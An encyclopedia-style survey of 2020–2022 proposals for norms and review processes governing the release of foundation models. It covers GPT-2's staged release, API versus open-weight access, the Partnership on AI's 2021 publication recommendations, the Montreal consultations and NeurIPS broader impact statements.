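# Proposals for community norms and review boards for releasing foundation models, 2020–2022

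## Release, openness and what makes a norm binding

Between 2020 and 2022, several groups proposed shared rules for what AI developers should publish and what they should hold back. Developers of large general-purpose systems such as OpenAI's GPT-3 disagreed about whether outsiders should get the systems themselves, supervised access, or only a description. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil-society groups, wrote recommendations for responsible publication. Researchers at Stanford proposed a review board, and three companies (Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs) issued a joint statement on deploying language models. Some of the proposals drew on biology and medicine, where committees already vetted risky research. None of the proposals became binding on developers.

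### Foundation models and their weights

A foundation model is trained on broad data, and people can adapt it to many tasks. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They chose "foundation" because such a model is unfinished on its own and serves as the common base for others.

GPT-3 is the usual example of a foundation model. A language model of this kind learns by repeatedly guessing the next word in an enormous amount of text and adjusting a very large set of internal numbers, called weights, to improve its guesses. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, up from 1.5 billion in its predecessor, GPT-2. Once training ends, the weights are more or less the model, and anyone with the file that contains them and enough hardware can run it. They can also change the model by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller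 set of examples, perhaps to answer medical questions or to remove its refusals. Any flaw in the original passes to everything that people build on it, so one developer's decision can affect people who have never heard of the developer.

### What a developer can still undo

Releasing a model means making all or part of it available outside the organisation that built it. In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, the May 2022 post that proposed the Stanford board, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for access by outside researchers. They also distinguish releases that give access to an existing model from those that help people build a new one (a paper, training code, data, computing time), which is useful under either definition.

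A developer that publishes a paper but withholds the model still cannot take back the knowledge in the paper. Liang and colleagues point out that a detailed enough paper could amount to releasing the model, at least for an organisation rich enough to follow the recipe, though they add that papers in practice leave too much out. EleutherAI, a volunteer collective formed in 2020 to replicate GPT-3 in the open, argued that the GPT-3 paper did more than 99% of the damage of GPT-3's release as soon as it appeared, because it showed how simple such a model was to build. The figure is rhetorical, and EleutherAI was defending its own plan to release a similar model. The dates also weaken its claim somewhat. OpenAI began offering access to GPT-3 in June 2020, but Meta did not offer outside researchers the weights and code of a language model that size until May 2022. Well-funded companies built such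 models sooner, which suggests that a paper does spread a capability, but first to those who can pay to reproduce it.

With an API (application programming interface), the user sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back, while the developer keeps the weights. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the developer can then monitor use, limit its rate, investigate abuse, revoke access, update the safeguards, or shut the service down entirely. Structured access is the general name for arrangements that let outsiders use a model while the developer controls how they use it.

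OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering GPT-3 through an API: it brought in revenue, the models were too large for most people to run, and OpenAI could respond to misuse. Customers also had to pass a review before their applications went live. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) later reported that it and Microsoft had detected and disrupted state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. If the hackers had had the weights, they could have run the models on their own machines, where OpenAI couldn't monitor them. Being able to detect and stop misuse is a real advantage of API access, although this example comes from a company that sells it. However, nobody can recall text that a user has already generated, and some research on a model's internals is impossible without the weights.

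Gated access to weights is a middle option between open and closed release. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) offered the model's weights to researchers on request, under a non-commercial licence. Staff screened each request by hand and sent successful applicants a download link. By late July 2022, according to Meta AI's *Applications of Meta's OPT-175B* (2022), more than 4,500 people and institutions had requested access and 668 entities had received it.

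Gating controls only who first receives a model. After that, the developer has little to rely on except the licence. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, calls gating unreliable as a technical mechanism because researchers can pass the files to one another, though she still considers it a useful barrier. She cites the leak of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose developer, Stability AI, planned to offer a hosted version first and release the weights later. The weights leaked after 12 days. Licence terms are also hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged military use of Meta's open-weight models, even though Meta's licence explicitly prohibited it.

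When a model's weights are open, anyone can download them, and the developer loses all the controls over each copy that an API would provide. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call such releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot withdraw weights that are already public. A corrected version helps only where users choose to install it. The public still benefits considerably from open weights, which allow private use on local machines, adaptation to languages that commercial providers neglect, and audits that do not need the developer's permission. The largest models require hardware that most people lack, which slows both misuse and legitimate use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, conclude that developers should test an open-weight model before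 release for what it can do after someone has removed its protections.

### GPT-2 and the quarrel of 2019

The argument over release became public in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2. OpenAI had trained the model on 8 million web pages and found that it could continue many kinds of passage in plausible prose. OpenAI published *Better language models and their implications* (2019) with a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset because it feared that people would use them to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

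By May the experiment was called staged release, which meant publishing progressively larger versions, with time between releases to study each one. OpenAI released versions with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

Many machine-learning researchers disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. Their field had strong norms of openness, as *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) describes, which let other people check results and build on them. Sam Bowman of New York University, in Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019), called the decision a "worst-of-both-worlds compromise" that slowed research without making anyone safer in the long run. Anima Anandkumar, of Caltech and Nvidia, thought the risks were still far off. Others suspected a bid for publicity. But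 people in AI policy largely welcomed the precaution, even if GPT-2 was not especially risky, according to a retrospective from CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University. To some extent, researchers were judging whether GPT-2 was dangerous, while policy specialists were considering whether the field should practise caution before it needed any.

The EFF, a digital-rights policy organisation, was an exception to this split. It warned that OpenAI was threatening a culture of open publication and asked for full access for academics. It also objected to "responsible disclosure", OpenAI's phrase for its approach. As *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) explains, the phrase comes from computer security, where the finder of a software flaw tells the software's maker first and the public later, so that the maker has time to write a patch. It is much less clear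 who was supposed to patch what while OpenAI withheld GPT-2.

Several outsiders went along with the experiment anyway. Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington adopted a similar staged approach. Connor Leahy, later a co-founder of EleutherAI, announced that he had replicated OpenAI's model and would publish it in defiance of the company, but he kept it private after talking with OpenAI and other researchers. Nothing obliged others to do the same, and two master's students at Brown University published their replica to show that a malicious actor could easily build one and that holding back was therefore futile. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated its work.

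When it released the full model in November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that fine-tuned versions could produce extremist propaganda, and OpenAI conceded that it could not know of every threat. Nine months without strong evidence of misuse do little to support either side, since one would expect the same result if the model was harmless, if the delay had worked, or if some misuse had gone unnoticed.

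### Where developers stood in May 2022

Three years later, developers had adopted quite different release practices. Liang and colleagues classed EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience (a research collaboration led by Hugging Face) as broadly open, and the other large developers as less open to varying degrees.

| Developer | What outsiders could get in May 2022 |
|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Open weights for anyone, up to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX-20B |
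| Meta | OPT-175B weights on application, for non-commercial research; smaller versions to download freely |
| BigScience | A commitment to openness; its large model BLOOM was still to come |
| OpenAI | An API, open to the general public |
| Microsoft | An API, for selected academics |
| Google and DeepMind | Papers only, for their largest models (PaLM and Gopher) |

"Broadly open" covered a range of practices. Meta vetted the people who wanted its biggest model. BigScience's openness was partly still a plan, since Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022) announced BLOOM's release only on 12 July. EleutherAI argued that safety researchers needed the weights of GPT-3-sized models and that large companies' gated APIs looked like "security theatre". Even so, it wrote that it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, because nobody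 could know what such a model might do.

Solaiman lists Gopher as fully closed, but Liang and colleagues count a published paper as a form of release. By their definition, DeepMind's paper on Gopher was a release.

Solaiman found that from 2018 to 2022, language models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be open, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to stay closed. Caution and commercial interest could each explain this pattern. The large companies had both motives, so their release policies alone cannot show which weighed more.

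These positions have since changed. Microsoft ended its academic programme. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in January 2025 that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open-sourcing its technology (Fortune, 2025). That August, OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model now draws over 3 million downloads a month.

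### Four tests of a binding norm

A community norm is a shared expectation about conduct that people in a field uphold through approval and criticism. The staged release of GPT-2 relied only on such a norm, which persuaded Leahy but not the Brown students. A binding rule has to work even on people who aren't persuaded. Whether it can depends on four tests, which are easiest to see by comparing a town's building code with a builders' trade association's leaflet on safe stairs.

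1. The duty is clear enough to breach. The code requires a handrail on any staircase above a certain number of steps, and anyone can look and see whether there is one. The leaflet urges builders to take proper care, and a builder who leaves the rail off can sincerely claim to have taken it.
2. Someone other than the developer checks. The town sends an inspector. Members of the association judge their own stairs.
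3. Breach costs something. The inspector can halt the work or refuse the certificate that lets a family move in. The association can send a disappointed letter.
4. The rule covers those who never signed. The code applies to every builder in town, including the one who finds handrails ugly. That builder probably never joined the association.

A rule can pass some of these tests and fail others, and a rule that fails them all can still be useful. A contract often passes the first three but fails the fourth because it binds only the parties to it. Under OpenAI's API terms, for example, customers faced a list of forbidden uses, a review before launch and the loss of access if they broke the rules. No outside body held OpenAI to comparable rules when it decided what to release.

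The fourth test is unusually demanding for AI models. Liang and colleagues worried that a single actor could do serious harm by releasing an unsafe and powerful model, even if everyone else had been careful. Disapproval from peers is a weak restraint on such an actor, especially when those peers disagree. Solaiman cites a survey in which only about half of language-processing researchers thought that professionals should bear responsibility for the misuse of systems they had publicly released. Open weights also make the second test harder. No penalty can bring back a file that thousands of people have copied, so open-weight models have to be inspected before release.

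## The Partnership on AI's recommendations for responsible publication, 2019–2021

In early March 2019, a few weeks after OpenAI announced GPT-2, the Partnership on AI and OpenAI held a dinner to try out a review panel for risky research as one possible way to settle the dispute over openness. The panel would review such research before publication. The Partnership worked on the problem for another two years, and in May 2021 it published six recommendations for researchers, their managers, and conferences and journals.

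### What the Partnership could ask of its members

Technology companies, civil-society organisations and academic institutions set up the Partnership on AI with multi-year grants from Apple, Amazon, Facebook (now Meta), Google and DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft. During this period it listed more than 100 members in 13 countries, including Amazon, the BBC and the American Civil Liberties Union. Over half of the members were non-profits. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, for-profit members pay dues and foundations give grants. The MacArthur Foundation, for instance, gave $750,000 over three years from 2022. The *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) describes the same mix of philanthropic and corporate money.

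The Partnership on AI is funded partly by technology companies, which might make it lenient towards them, and it has some rules to guard against this. *Transparency and Governance* explains that its main corporate funding goes to general operations, so that a company cannot pay for a particular project. Companies and non-profits hold equal numbers of board seats, and directors do not decide what a project concludes. Members contribute to the Partnership's decisions "but never individually dictate" them.

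These rules make it harder for a company to veto a recommendation it dislikes, but do nothing to make it follow one. The published rules cover how an organisation joins and what it pays, but include no penalty for a member that ignores the Partnership's advice.

Members can also leave. *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI* reports that Baidu, which joined in 2018 as the first and only Chinese member, later withdrew, citing high fees and its own finances. Access Now, a digital-rights group, gave a more damaging reason when it resigned in October 2020. It had joined hoping to affect how companies behave, but wrote that it did not find that the Partnership had "influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". This was one former member's view of the whole organisation and did not single out its work on publication. It still bears on that work, because the Partnership was then midway through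 writing recommendations that companies would have to adopt voluntarily.

### The dinner and the survey

*When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, by Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, describes the dinner. Participants played the review panel of an imaginary technology company and had to decide whether it should publish a hypothetical advance, consisting of a paper, code, training data and a trained model. The groups considered breakthroughs in generating video, in finding software vulnerabilities automatically, and in conversation and reading comprehension. One of the Partnership's working groups ran the same exercise at its own meeting.

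The participants soon realized that if one company withheld a result, another lab might well reach it within months or a few years and publish it. Asking what a delay would achieve therefore seemed more realistic than asking whether a panel could suppress the work for good. A delay helps only if somebody uses the time to prepare, as a software maker does when it writes a patch. Nobody can patch convincing fake video because, as the Partnership on AI later put it, the vulnerability is a feature of the human visual system. Researchers who build detectors for fake video are one group to warn, but somebody would have to vet them, since anyone can claim to be such a researcher.

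Several participants doubted that a company could keep a large project quiet, and thought a leak might force it to decide about publication before it was ready. Many thought misuse was easiest to prevent at the design stage, before a team had spent its budget on something it might not be able to publish.

Afterwards the hosts surveyed 20 AI researchers, a sample that Leibowicz and colleagues themselves call "unscientific". One group of respondents thought openness was still the best norm in almost all cases, another thought review before publication might be appropriate and useful, and a third thought researchers should share sensitive work within trusted groups. They agreed that if the field did restrict openness, it should standardise the norms and the terms of review rather than let each organisation design its own.

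This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because people can want a common rule while disagreeing about what it should be. Supporters of openness might favour standardisation to stop a company such as OpenAI from deciding alone, while supporters of review might favour it to make holdouts comply. The survey found support for coordination but did not show which rules the researchers would accept.

The Partnership nonetheless had good reasons to care about coordination. Its project page describes how conscientious researchers can lose out by acting alone. If a company delays a system to work on safeguards, a competitor may use the delay to launch a similar system without any. If a team withholds training data because it is too sensitive, a conference that requires public data may reject its paper. The page also describes a possible abuse of caution, in which a company keeps its work secret to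 protect intellectual property and calls this responsible publication. In a 2020 job advertisement, *Publication Norms Research Fellow*, the Partnership named coordination problems and a lack of resources as the main obstacles to better practice.

The Partnership drafted a few of the missing practical resources. It described several alternatives to immediate release. A team could wait until safeguards existed, announce a fixed release date in advance, or wait for an outside event, such as a rival group nearing the same result. Researchers who wait risk losing credit for a discovery. One suggested remedy was to publish a cryptographic hash of the paper. This short code, computed from the text, does not reveal the contents but lets the researchers prove later that they had already written the paper.

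The Partnership also imagined a pool of advisers, including security specialists, ethicists, representatives of affected communities and science-fiction writers. Companies could consult them about difficult cases under non-disclosure agreements, and organisations that took the advice might earn a stamp of approval. This arrangement would have been the closest thing to outside inspection in the project, but it did not become one of the six recommendations.

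### The Montreal consultations

The Partnership took the question to a wider public in May 2020. It held two open meetups, on 13 and 20 May, with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit that works on public understanding of AI. The institute then wrote up its own proposals, which it summarises in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Report on Publications Norms for Responsible AI* (2020). There were six:

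1. Create tools for publication decisions, such as benchmarks or outside expert panels, and keep a record of papers that publishers reject as too risky.
2. Allow extra pages so that authors can report negative results.
3. Build a network of peers to assess the risks and benefits of new models, with each reviewer imagining how people in different social positions would fare.
4. Require statements of broader impact at all conferences and journals.
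5. Have researchers publish their expected results, including social effects, before they start.
6. Change peer review so that riskier papers face stricter requirements.

Extra pages for negative results have little to do with dangerous research. The proposal to change peer review is the most detailed, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) offers a way to calculate how risky a paper is. Reviewers start from a fixed list of risks, each with a weight for how bad its consequences could be. Each reviewer gives every risk a score from 0 to 5 for how likely it is. For each reviewer, the journal multiplies scores by weights and adds up the results:

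reviewer's total = (weight of risk 1 × score for risk 1) + (weight of risk 2 × score for risk 2) + …

It then averages the totals. If the average exceeds a threshold, the journal rejects the paper, sends it to outside experts or publishes it under stricter conditions.

Suppose that impersonation has a weight of 5 and biased output a weight of 2, and that the threshold is 18. One reviewer scores the two risks 4 and 1, for a total of 22. Another scores them 2 and 3, for a total of 16. The average is 19, so the paper goes to the experts. If the second reviewer had scored impersonation one point lower, the average would have been 16.5 and the paper would have skipped expert review. The institute conceded that such a scheme could wrongly pass a risky model and suggested that publishers track their errors and adjust. Tracking errors would be difficult, because nobody learns what harm a rejected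 paper would have done.

The institute also discussed seven drawbacks of stricter norms. One was a "black market" in which researchers circulate rejected work without scrutiny. The institute thought this unlikely because most AI researchers work for universities or companies and need respectable publications to advance. This reasoning applies more to young academics than to companies. OpenAI, for example, announced GPT-2 on its own website and needed no journal's approval.

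Another drawback was that a publisher with a conflict of interest could suppress unwelcome findings and describe this as responsible release. To address this, the institute wanted publishers to keep a public list of rejected papers, with reasons, and to hear appeals. The list would make biased rejections easier to spot, but it would also help people looking for dangerous papers.

### The six recommendations of May 2021

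Rosie Campbell, then at the Partnership on AI, led the writing of its white paper *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, dated 6 May 2021. The paper covers "downstream consequences", the effects that research has on society, usually once somebody applies it, including accidents, malicious use and inappropriate applications. The Partnership distinguished these from research ethics, which concerns how researchers treat participants and data while doing the work. Research that treats participants well can still have harmful downstream consequences, for example by producing a tool that helps a stalker.

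Some researchers whom the Partnership consulted thought that they were not responsible for such effects and that their job was to advance science. The Partnership answered that scientists' expertise does not remove their obligations as members of society. It added that governments and companies fund AI research because they expect it to affect the world. On that view, it is awkward for the field to accept this funding and then disclaim responsibility for the effects.

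The Partnership on AI made two recommendations to individual researchers. The first was to disclose more in their papers about the size of the contribution they claim, what motivates it, what its downstream consequences might be, and how much computing they used. The computing figure helps others reproduce the work and estimate its environmental impact. It also indicates who could copy the work, since many more people could reproduce a model that takes a week on one machine than one that needs a data centre. The second was to make it normal to discuss consequences, by holding seminars, asking managers and colleagues what they foresee, and working with people in other disciplines.

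The Partnership asked research leaders in companies and universities to review possible consequences early, including when a team is first forming its ideas. The review could be a formal approval process or a regular discussion, but should be more thorough for high-stakes work. Leaders could bring in a social scientist, seek views from vulnerable communities, and publish how their review works. The Partnership admitted that this would be less rigorous than the institutional review boards that vet research on human subjects, but recommended it partly because it would be lighter and more flexible. It also asked leaders to praise researchers who identify negative consequences. Researchers who point out a danger may reasonably fear losing a grant, a publication or a client, and praise from a manager offsets some of that fear.

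The Partnership on AI directed its last two recommendations at conferences and journals, which should expand peer review to cover how well authors engage with downstream consequences and set up a separate process to decide what to do about papers that pose a serious risk. If a risky paper is otherwise good enough to accept, the venue should look for a way to publish some of it, such as redacting a section, releasing the work in stages or limiting the code to people it has vetted.

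### Why the Partnership scaled reflection to contribution

The Partnership on AI proposed that the amount of original reflection on harms in a paper be proportional to the contribution the paper claims, because if every author had to discuss every possible harm, most would write the same paragraph. For example, anyone who improves facial recognition contributes in some degree to surveillance, and readers would learn nothing from seeing this repeated in a thousand papers. Under this proposal, researchers who make a small improvement can cite someone else's fuller discussion in a sentence or two. Those who present a major advance or a novel application should write more and concentrate on what their work newly makes possible.

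The Montreal proposal also scaled the burden, but by risk, which can give a different result. A modest improvement to a technology with well-known harmful uses could make it good enough for people to deploy widely, yet the Partnership's measure would require only a short statement from the author. The Partnership addressed this problem in a footnote, arguing that there is little gain in making authors list harms everyone already knows, and that the separate risk review should handle such cases. Proportionality therefore depends on a conference having that review. If a conference adopted only the statement requirement, the papers described in the footnote would pass with little scrutiny.

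The Partnership also noted that authors might understate their contribution to avoid the work. In academic publishing this is probably a minor problem, because authors who understate their contribution give reviewers a reason to reject the paper.

### Why it separated candour from danger

Reviewers assess an author's discussion of consequences much as they assess a literature review, by checking whether it is relevant, deep enough and properly cited. They do not have to decide whether the world would be better off without the paper. That decision needs other expertise, and the Partnership wanted a multidisciplinary group to make it.

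A conference can also encourage frankness by rewarding a good discussion of risk separately from judging the risk itself, so that an honest author can get a high mark even when the research is alarming. If the same reviewers read an author's frank account of the dangers and then reject the paper because of them, other authors will learn to be less frank. The Partnership also warned against judging a paper's risk solely by the dangers its author admits to, since the author may have missed some or left them out.

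This arrangement reduces but does not remove the penalty for honesty. The risk panel sees a paper only after someone flags it, and an author who describes a danger vividly gives reviewers the most to flag. An author who expects the panel to delay publication while a rival team works on the same idea still has a reason to be vague. The arrangement works best if the panel rarely withholds anything. The Partnership hoped for this because it thought conferences and journals would seldom need to deal with risks if teams did so early.

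### A face-swapping paper, from plan to publication

The Partnership's own example of research with clear risks is video manipulation, which people can use to make sexual deepfakes of someone without consent. Face swapping also has a legitimate use in film effects. Suppose that a university lab wants to build a face-swapping method that needs a single photograph of the target, where earlier methods needed hundreds. (The lab and the numbers are invented.)

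While the project is still being planned, the head of the lab asks who might misuse it. Someone points out that existing tools mainly threaten celebrities, because so many pictures of them are available, but a method that works from one photograph would threaten anyone with a profile picture. The lab decides to develop a detector for the new fakes alongside the method.

A few months later, a doctoral student presents the project at a seminar and invites a colleague who studies online abuse. The colleague says that schoolchildren would be easy targets and that their classmates would be the likely culprits. The student raises this concern with the lab, where it is unwelcome because the deadline is near. The head of the lab thanks the student in front of the group and gives the team time to address the concern.

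The authors then write in the paper that their advance is to reduce the number of photographs needed from hundreds to one, and that they intend the method for film effects. They cite earlier work on the general harms of deepfakes and use their own paragraphs to discuss what changes when one photograph is enough. They report that training took two days on one graphics card. A reader can infer that a teenager with a gaming computer could repeat it.

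At the conference, the ordinary reviewers judge the quality of this discussion. They would have marked the paper down for offering only a stock paragraph about misinformation. Instead, they give it a high mark and flag it for a separate panel, whose members know about online abuse and the law. The panel considers how to publish the paper. It might accept the paper and the detector but ask the authors to share the code only with vetted researchers.

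The procedure might do some good here, especially at the planning stage, where the lab gained a detector it would not otherwise have built. But it is easy to avoid. If the authors had posted the paper and code online before submitting them, as is common in AI, the panel would have been reviewing work that anyone could already download. The Partnership knew that research often bypasses peer review and asked authors to make the same disclosures even then, but it offered no substitute for the panel.

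### The dangers the Partnership saw in its own advice

A chapter of the Partnership's white paper covers how the recommendations might go wrong. Some of the dangers are mundane, such as researchers' deadlines and peer reviewers' excessive workloads. The Partnership suggested a database of experts who could share the reviewing, but noted that reviewers usually work unpaid and that some of these experts would have no employer to pay for their time.

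A badly run process could also become box-ticking, which would annoy researchers and make them sceptical of better processes later. To avoid this, the Partnership wanted conferences to provide guidance and examples, decide quickly, explain their decisions and secure support from senior people. This advice is sensible, but it only describes what a well-run process looks like.

False security is harder to guard against. Authors and reviewers who have completed a risk discussion may believe they have found all the risks, and may be less watchful than if they had never looked. The Partnership's answer was to have researchers reflect on risks throughout the research rather than once at the end. This helps with risks that become visible during a project, but does little about those that appear years after publication, when the authors have moved on to other work.

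Authors have reasons to hide serious risks, which is one argument for separate review. The Partnership added that companies might write at length about harmless problems to distract from those in their core business. An honest discussion of misuse could also give malicious readers ideas. For such cases, the Partnership suggested that reviewers still require the discussion but that the venue redact parts before publishing it.

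Finally, review could curtail scientific inquiry. Much useful technology came from basic research with no obvious application, and a panel that asks for social benefits might discourage such research. The Partnership's clearest answer was that, for most research, the responsible course is to publish as widely as possible, and that venues should redact or stage a release only in rare cases where the risks outweigh the benefits of openness. It did not say how to recognise those cases. It suggested sorting AI research into risk levels, as biologists do with laboratory work, but left this for the future because the field had not agreed on what made research risky. It pointed to international human-rights law as common ground for people who disagree about values.

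### Products left for later

The Partnership used "publication" broadly, to include blog posts, preprints and open-source code as well as papers, but its recommendations did not cover products. It acknowledged that the line between disseminating AI research and deploying a product is often unclear, and that the industry lacked safety standards like aviation's. On deployment, it only encouraged companies to work with others on common protocols.

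Leaving out product decisions was a large omission for foundation models. The recommendations clearly covered a paper like the one on GPT-3, but not OpenAI's decisions about who could use GPT-3 through its API, for what purposes and after what checks. By 2021, such decisions shaped how most people would encounter a model of this kind. The Partnership did not issue guidance on deploying foundation models until 2023.

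### What happened after May 2021

On 19 May, a *Nature Machine Intelligence* editorial, *How to be responsible in AI publication* (2021), welcomed the white paper as "timely advice". The journal also made a small change to its policy, announcing that it would ask for an ethical statement with papers that involve identifying people and related sensitive data. The journal was not independent of the white paper, however, as the Partnership thanks Liesbeth Venema, a member of the journal's staff, for a significant contribution to it.

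NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference that had required impact statements in 2020, published fuller ethics guidelines in August 2021. NeurIPS (2021) named the Partnership's white paper as one of three papers that had called for more structure and transparency. The conference had announced its new author checklist in March, before the white paper came out, so the Partnership was at most one influence among several.

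The Partnership's later work concentrated on conferences. It had already co-hosted a full-day workshop at NeurIPS in 2020, described in its *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research*. In 2021 Campbell and her colleague Madhulika Srikumar ran an informal session at ICLR, another large conference, for researchers struggling with the new requirements. Srikumar and Campbell (2021), in *Publication Norms in Responsible AI (#2)*, invited them to bring questions and meet others with the same difficulties.

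In February 2022 the Partnership and two research organisations, CIFAR in Canada and the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, held a workshop for conference organisers. CIFAR's report on the workshop, *A Culture of Ethical AI* (2022), offers five main ideas. Organisers could combine checklists with open-ended statements, train reviewers with practical exercises, give affected communities a place at conferences, award prizes for papers that handle ethics well, and slow the pace with rolling deadlines. The hosts called these a "menu of options", so organisers could adopt some and skip the rest. The 2021 recommendations were also voluntary, but they set out what each group should do.

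Srikumar, Finlay and colleagues, who were behind the project, wrote in *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* (2022) that ethics review had "yet to be widely adopted" and that most conferences and journals had not started it. They called for more research into what works, more experiments, and regular meetings for organisers to share their experience. They suggested that venues might start by making ethics review voluntary for authors. They also noted that the top computer-vision conferences, where one would expect to find a face-swapping paper, had no such process, although their subject is much closer to policing and other applications than most of what NeurIPS publishes.

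### The one member that reported using the advice

Meta is the clearest example of a member saying it followed the recommendations. When it released OPT-175B in May 2022, Meta AI wrote that it was following the Partnership's guidelines for researchers, along with guidance from the US standards agency NIST. It published its notes and the full daily logbook of the model's training, and disclosed how much computing and human labour the work took. Developers had usually omitted such details. In the Partnership on AI's *Recommendations in Practice*, Susan Zhang, one of the lead researchers, said the team was fortunate to have the recommendations because best practices often do not exist yet in a fast-moving field.

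The logbook was unusually candid, and other researchers could learn from it, but the release is weak evidence that the Partnership changed Meta's behaviour. Meta had helped to found and fund the Partnership. Y-Lan Boureau, a Meta researcher, had commented on drafts of the white paper and later advised the OPT-175B team on responsible conduct. Meta also presented the release as part of its commitment to open science, so the advice to disclose more matched what the company already wanted to do. Stronger evidence would be a case where the recommendations led a member to withhold or delay something it wanted to release, but no member is known to have reported one.

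Meta's example also shows that the duty to disclose risks left developers to decide whether to fix them before release. The company candidly reported that OPT-175B readily produced toxic text, and that it had chosen not to apply known remedies because it wanted a replica of GPT-3. This report satisfied the request that researchers disclose risks.

There is little evidence that the white paper had influence elsewhere. Srikumar and colleagues mention efforts at DeepMind, OpenAI and other companies to review research or share lessons, but do not credit these efforts to the white paper. Meta AI later said it was working with the Partnership on industry-wide norms for when and how to release large models, which suggests Meta did not think the 2021 recommendations had settled the matter.

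### The recommendations against the four tests

Some of the recommendations were too vague for anyone to tell clearly whether they had been followed. It is easy to check whether a paper reports how much computing the work used, but much harder to judge whether its discussion of consequences was proportional to its contribution, or whether a manager commended someone enough. The Partnership deliberately kept the wording flexible because it was writing for both university groups and large corporations, and it called the recommendations a first step.

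The Partnership's recommendations for researchers and their managers included no outside check. It encouraged leaders to publish how they reviewed research but gave no one the job of reading what they published. Conferences and journals can reject papers, and their reviewers usually work for other institutions, so a venue that adopted the last two recommendations would have supplied both an outside check and a penalty for failing it. That penalty is considerable in a field where jobs and grants depend on publication. The Partnership could not make any venue adopt those two recommendations, and most did not.

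The recommendations' weakest point was their coverage. The Partnership addressed the whole field, including people who had never heard of it, but it had no power over non-members and very little over its own members. People from Google, OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft and Facebook contributed to the white paper or commented on it, but the Partnership stated that the result did not represent the views of any particular member. No company had signed a commitment to follow the recommendations. Even if every conference had adopted all of the advice, a developer could still have published a paper, code and model weights on its own website without any review.

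## Ethics review at NeurIPS and in Stanford's grant funding

NeurIPS and Stanford could withhold publication or funding over ethical concerns, while the Partnership on AI controlled neither. From 2020, NeurIPS could reject a paper on ethical grounds, a year before the Partnership advised conferences to review risky papers separately. Stanford withheld some research grants until the applicants had answered a panel's questions about possible harm to society.

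### The broader impact statement of 2020

A NeurIPS paper matters to a researcher's career because computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences rather than in journals. Early in 2020 the organisers announced that every submission had to include a broader impact statement covering the work's ethical aspects and its future consequences for society, both good and bad. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and researchers with very theoretical papers could write that the question did not apply. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, note that the rule mirrored an earlier proposal by Brent Hecht and other computer scientists to make such reflection part of peer review.

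The conference also set up an ethics review, which Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues describe in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021). Ordinary reviewers checked whether the impact statement was adequate and could flag papers that raised ethical concerns. Flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to a pool of ethics advisers. Thirteen papers reached the advisers. The conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the impact statement or remove problematic datasets. Because the advisers saw only papers that were otherwise likely to be accepted, the thirteen cases don't show how many of the 9,000-odd submissions raised ethical problems.

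NeurIPS's guidance on rejection was confusing. Its FAQ said that it would not reject a paper solely because of the impact statement, while its call for papers said that it might reject one for ethical considerations. Strictly speaking, the two are compatible, since a poor statement is different from harmful research. But the guidance didn't make clear whether a candid statement could get a paper flagged, which an author would want to know when deciding how frank to be.

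### What the authors wrote

Most authors wrote a short paragraph for the statement. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the 2020 proceedings and found an average length of 169 words. In about 10% of papers, the authors effectively opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable". The organisers had offered theorists an exemption, but the opt-out rate among theory papers was only 25%.

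For *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) surveyed 50 researchers, 37 of whom had submitted to the conference. The vast majority of those 37 had spent less than two hours on the statement. More than three quarters believed that nobody took the statements into account, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would assess them. One respondent wrote: "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Abuhamad and Rheault recruited respondents through mailing lists, chat groups and social media, so the sample may overrepresent people with strong feelings about the rule. However, the published statements were short, which suggests that low effort was common.

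Respondents had mixed views of the requirement. While 56% thought "broader impact" was the wrong way to frame it, 44% thought it was the right way, and some supporters said the thinking it required was the most valuable part. When asked what would have helped, 92% wanted examples of good statements, of which the organisers had supplied very few.

Nanayakkara and colleagues read a random sample of 300 statements and grouped their contents by theme. The most common theme they counted was efficiency, in 30% of statements, followed by bias and fairness (24%), robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%). Efficiency is mostly a technical strength, and authors often presented it as a benefit without saying who would gain from it. Effects on the environment appeared in 10% of statements and effects on employment in 6%. Only 18 of the 300 discussed effects on the media, such as fake news and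 deepfakes, but the sample covered all of machine learning, and many of the papers had little to do with generating text or images.

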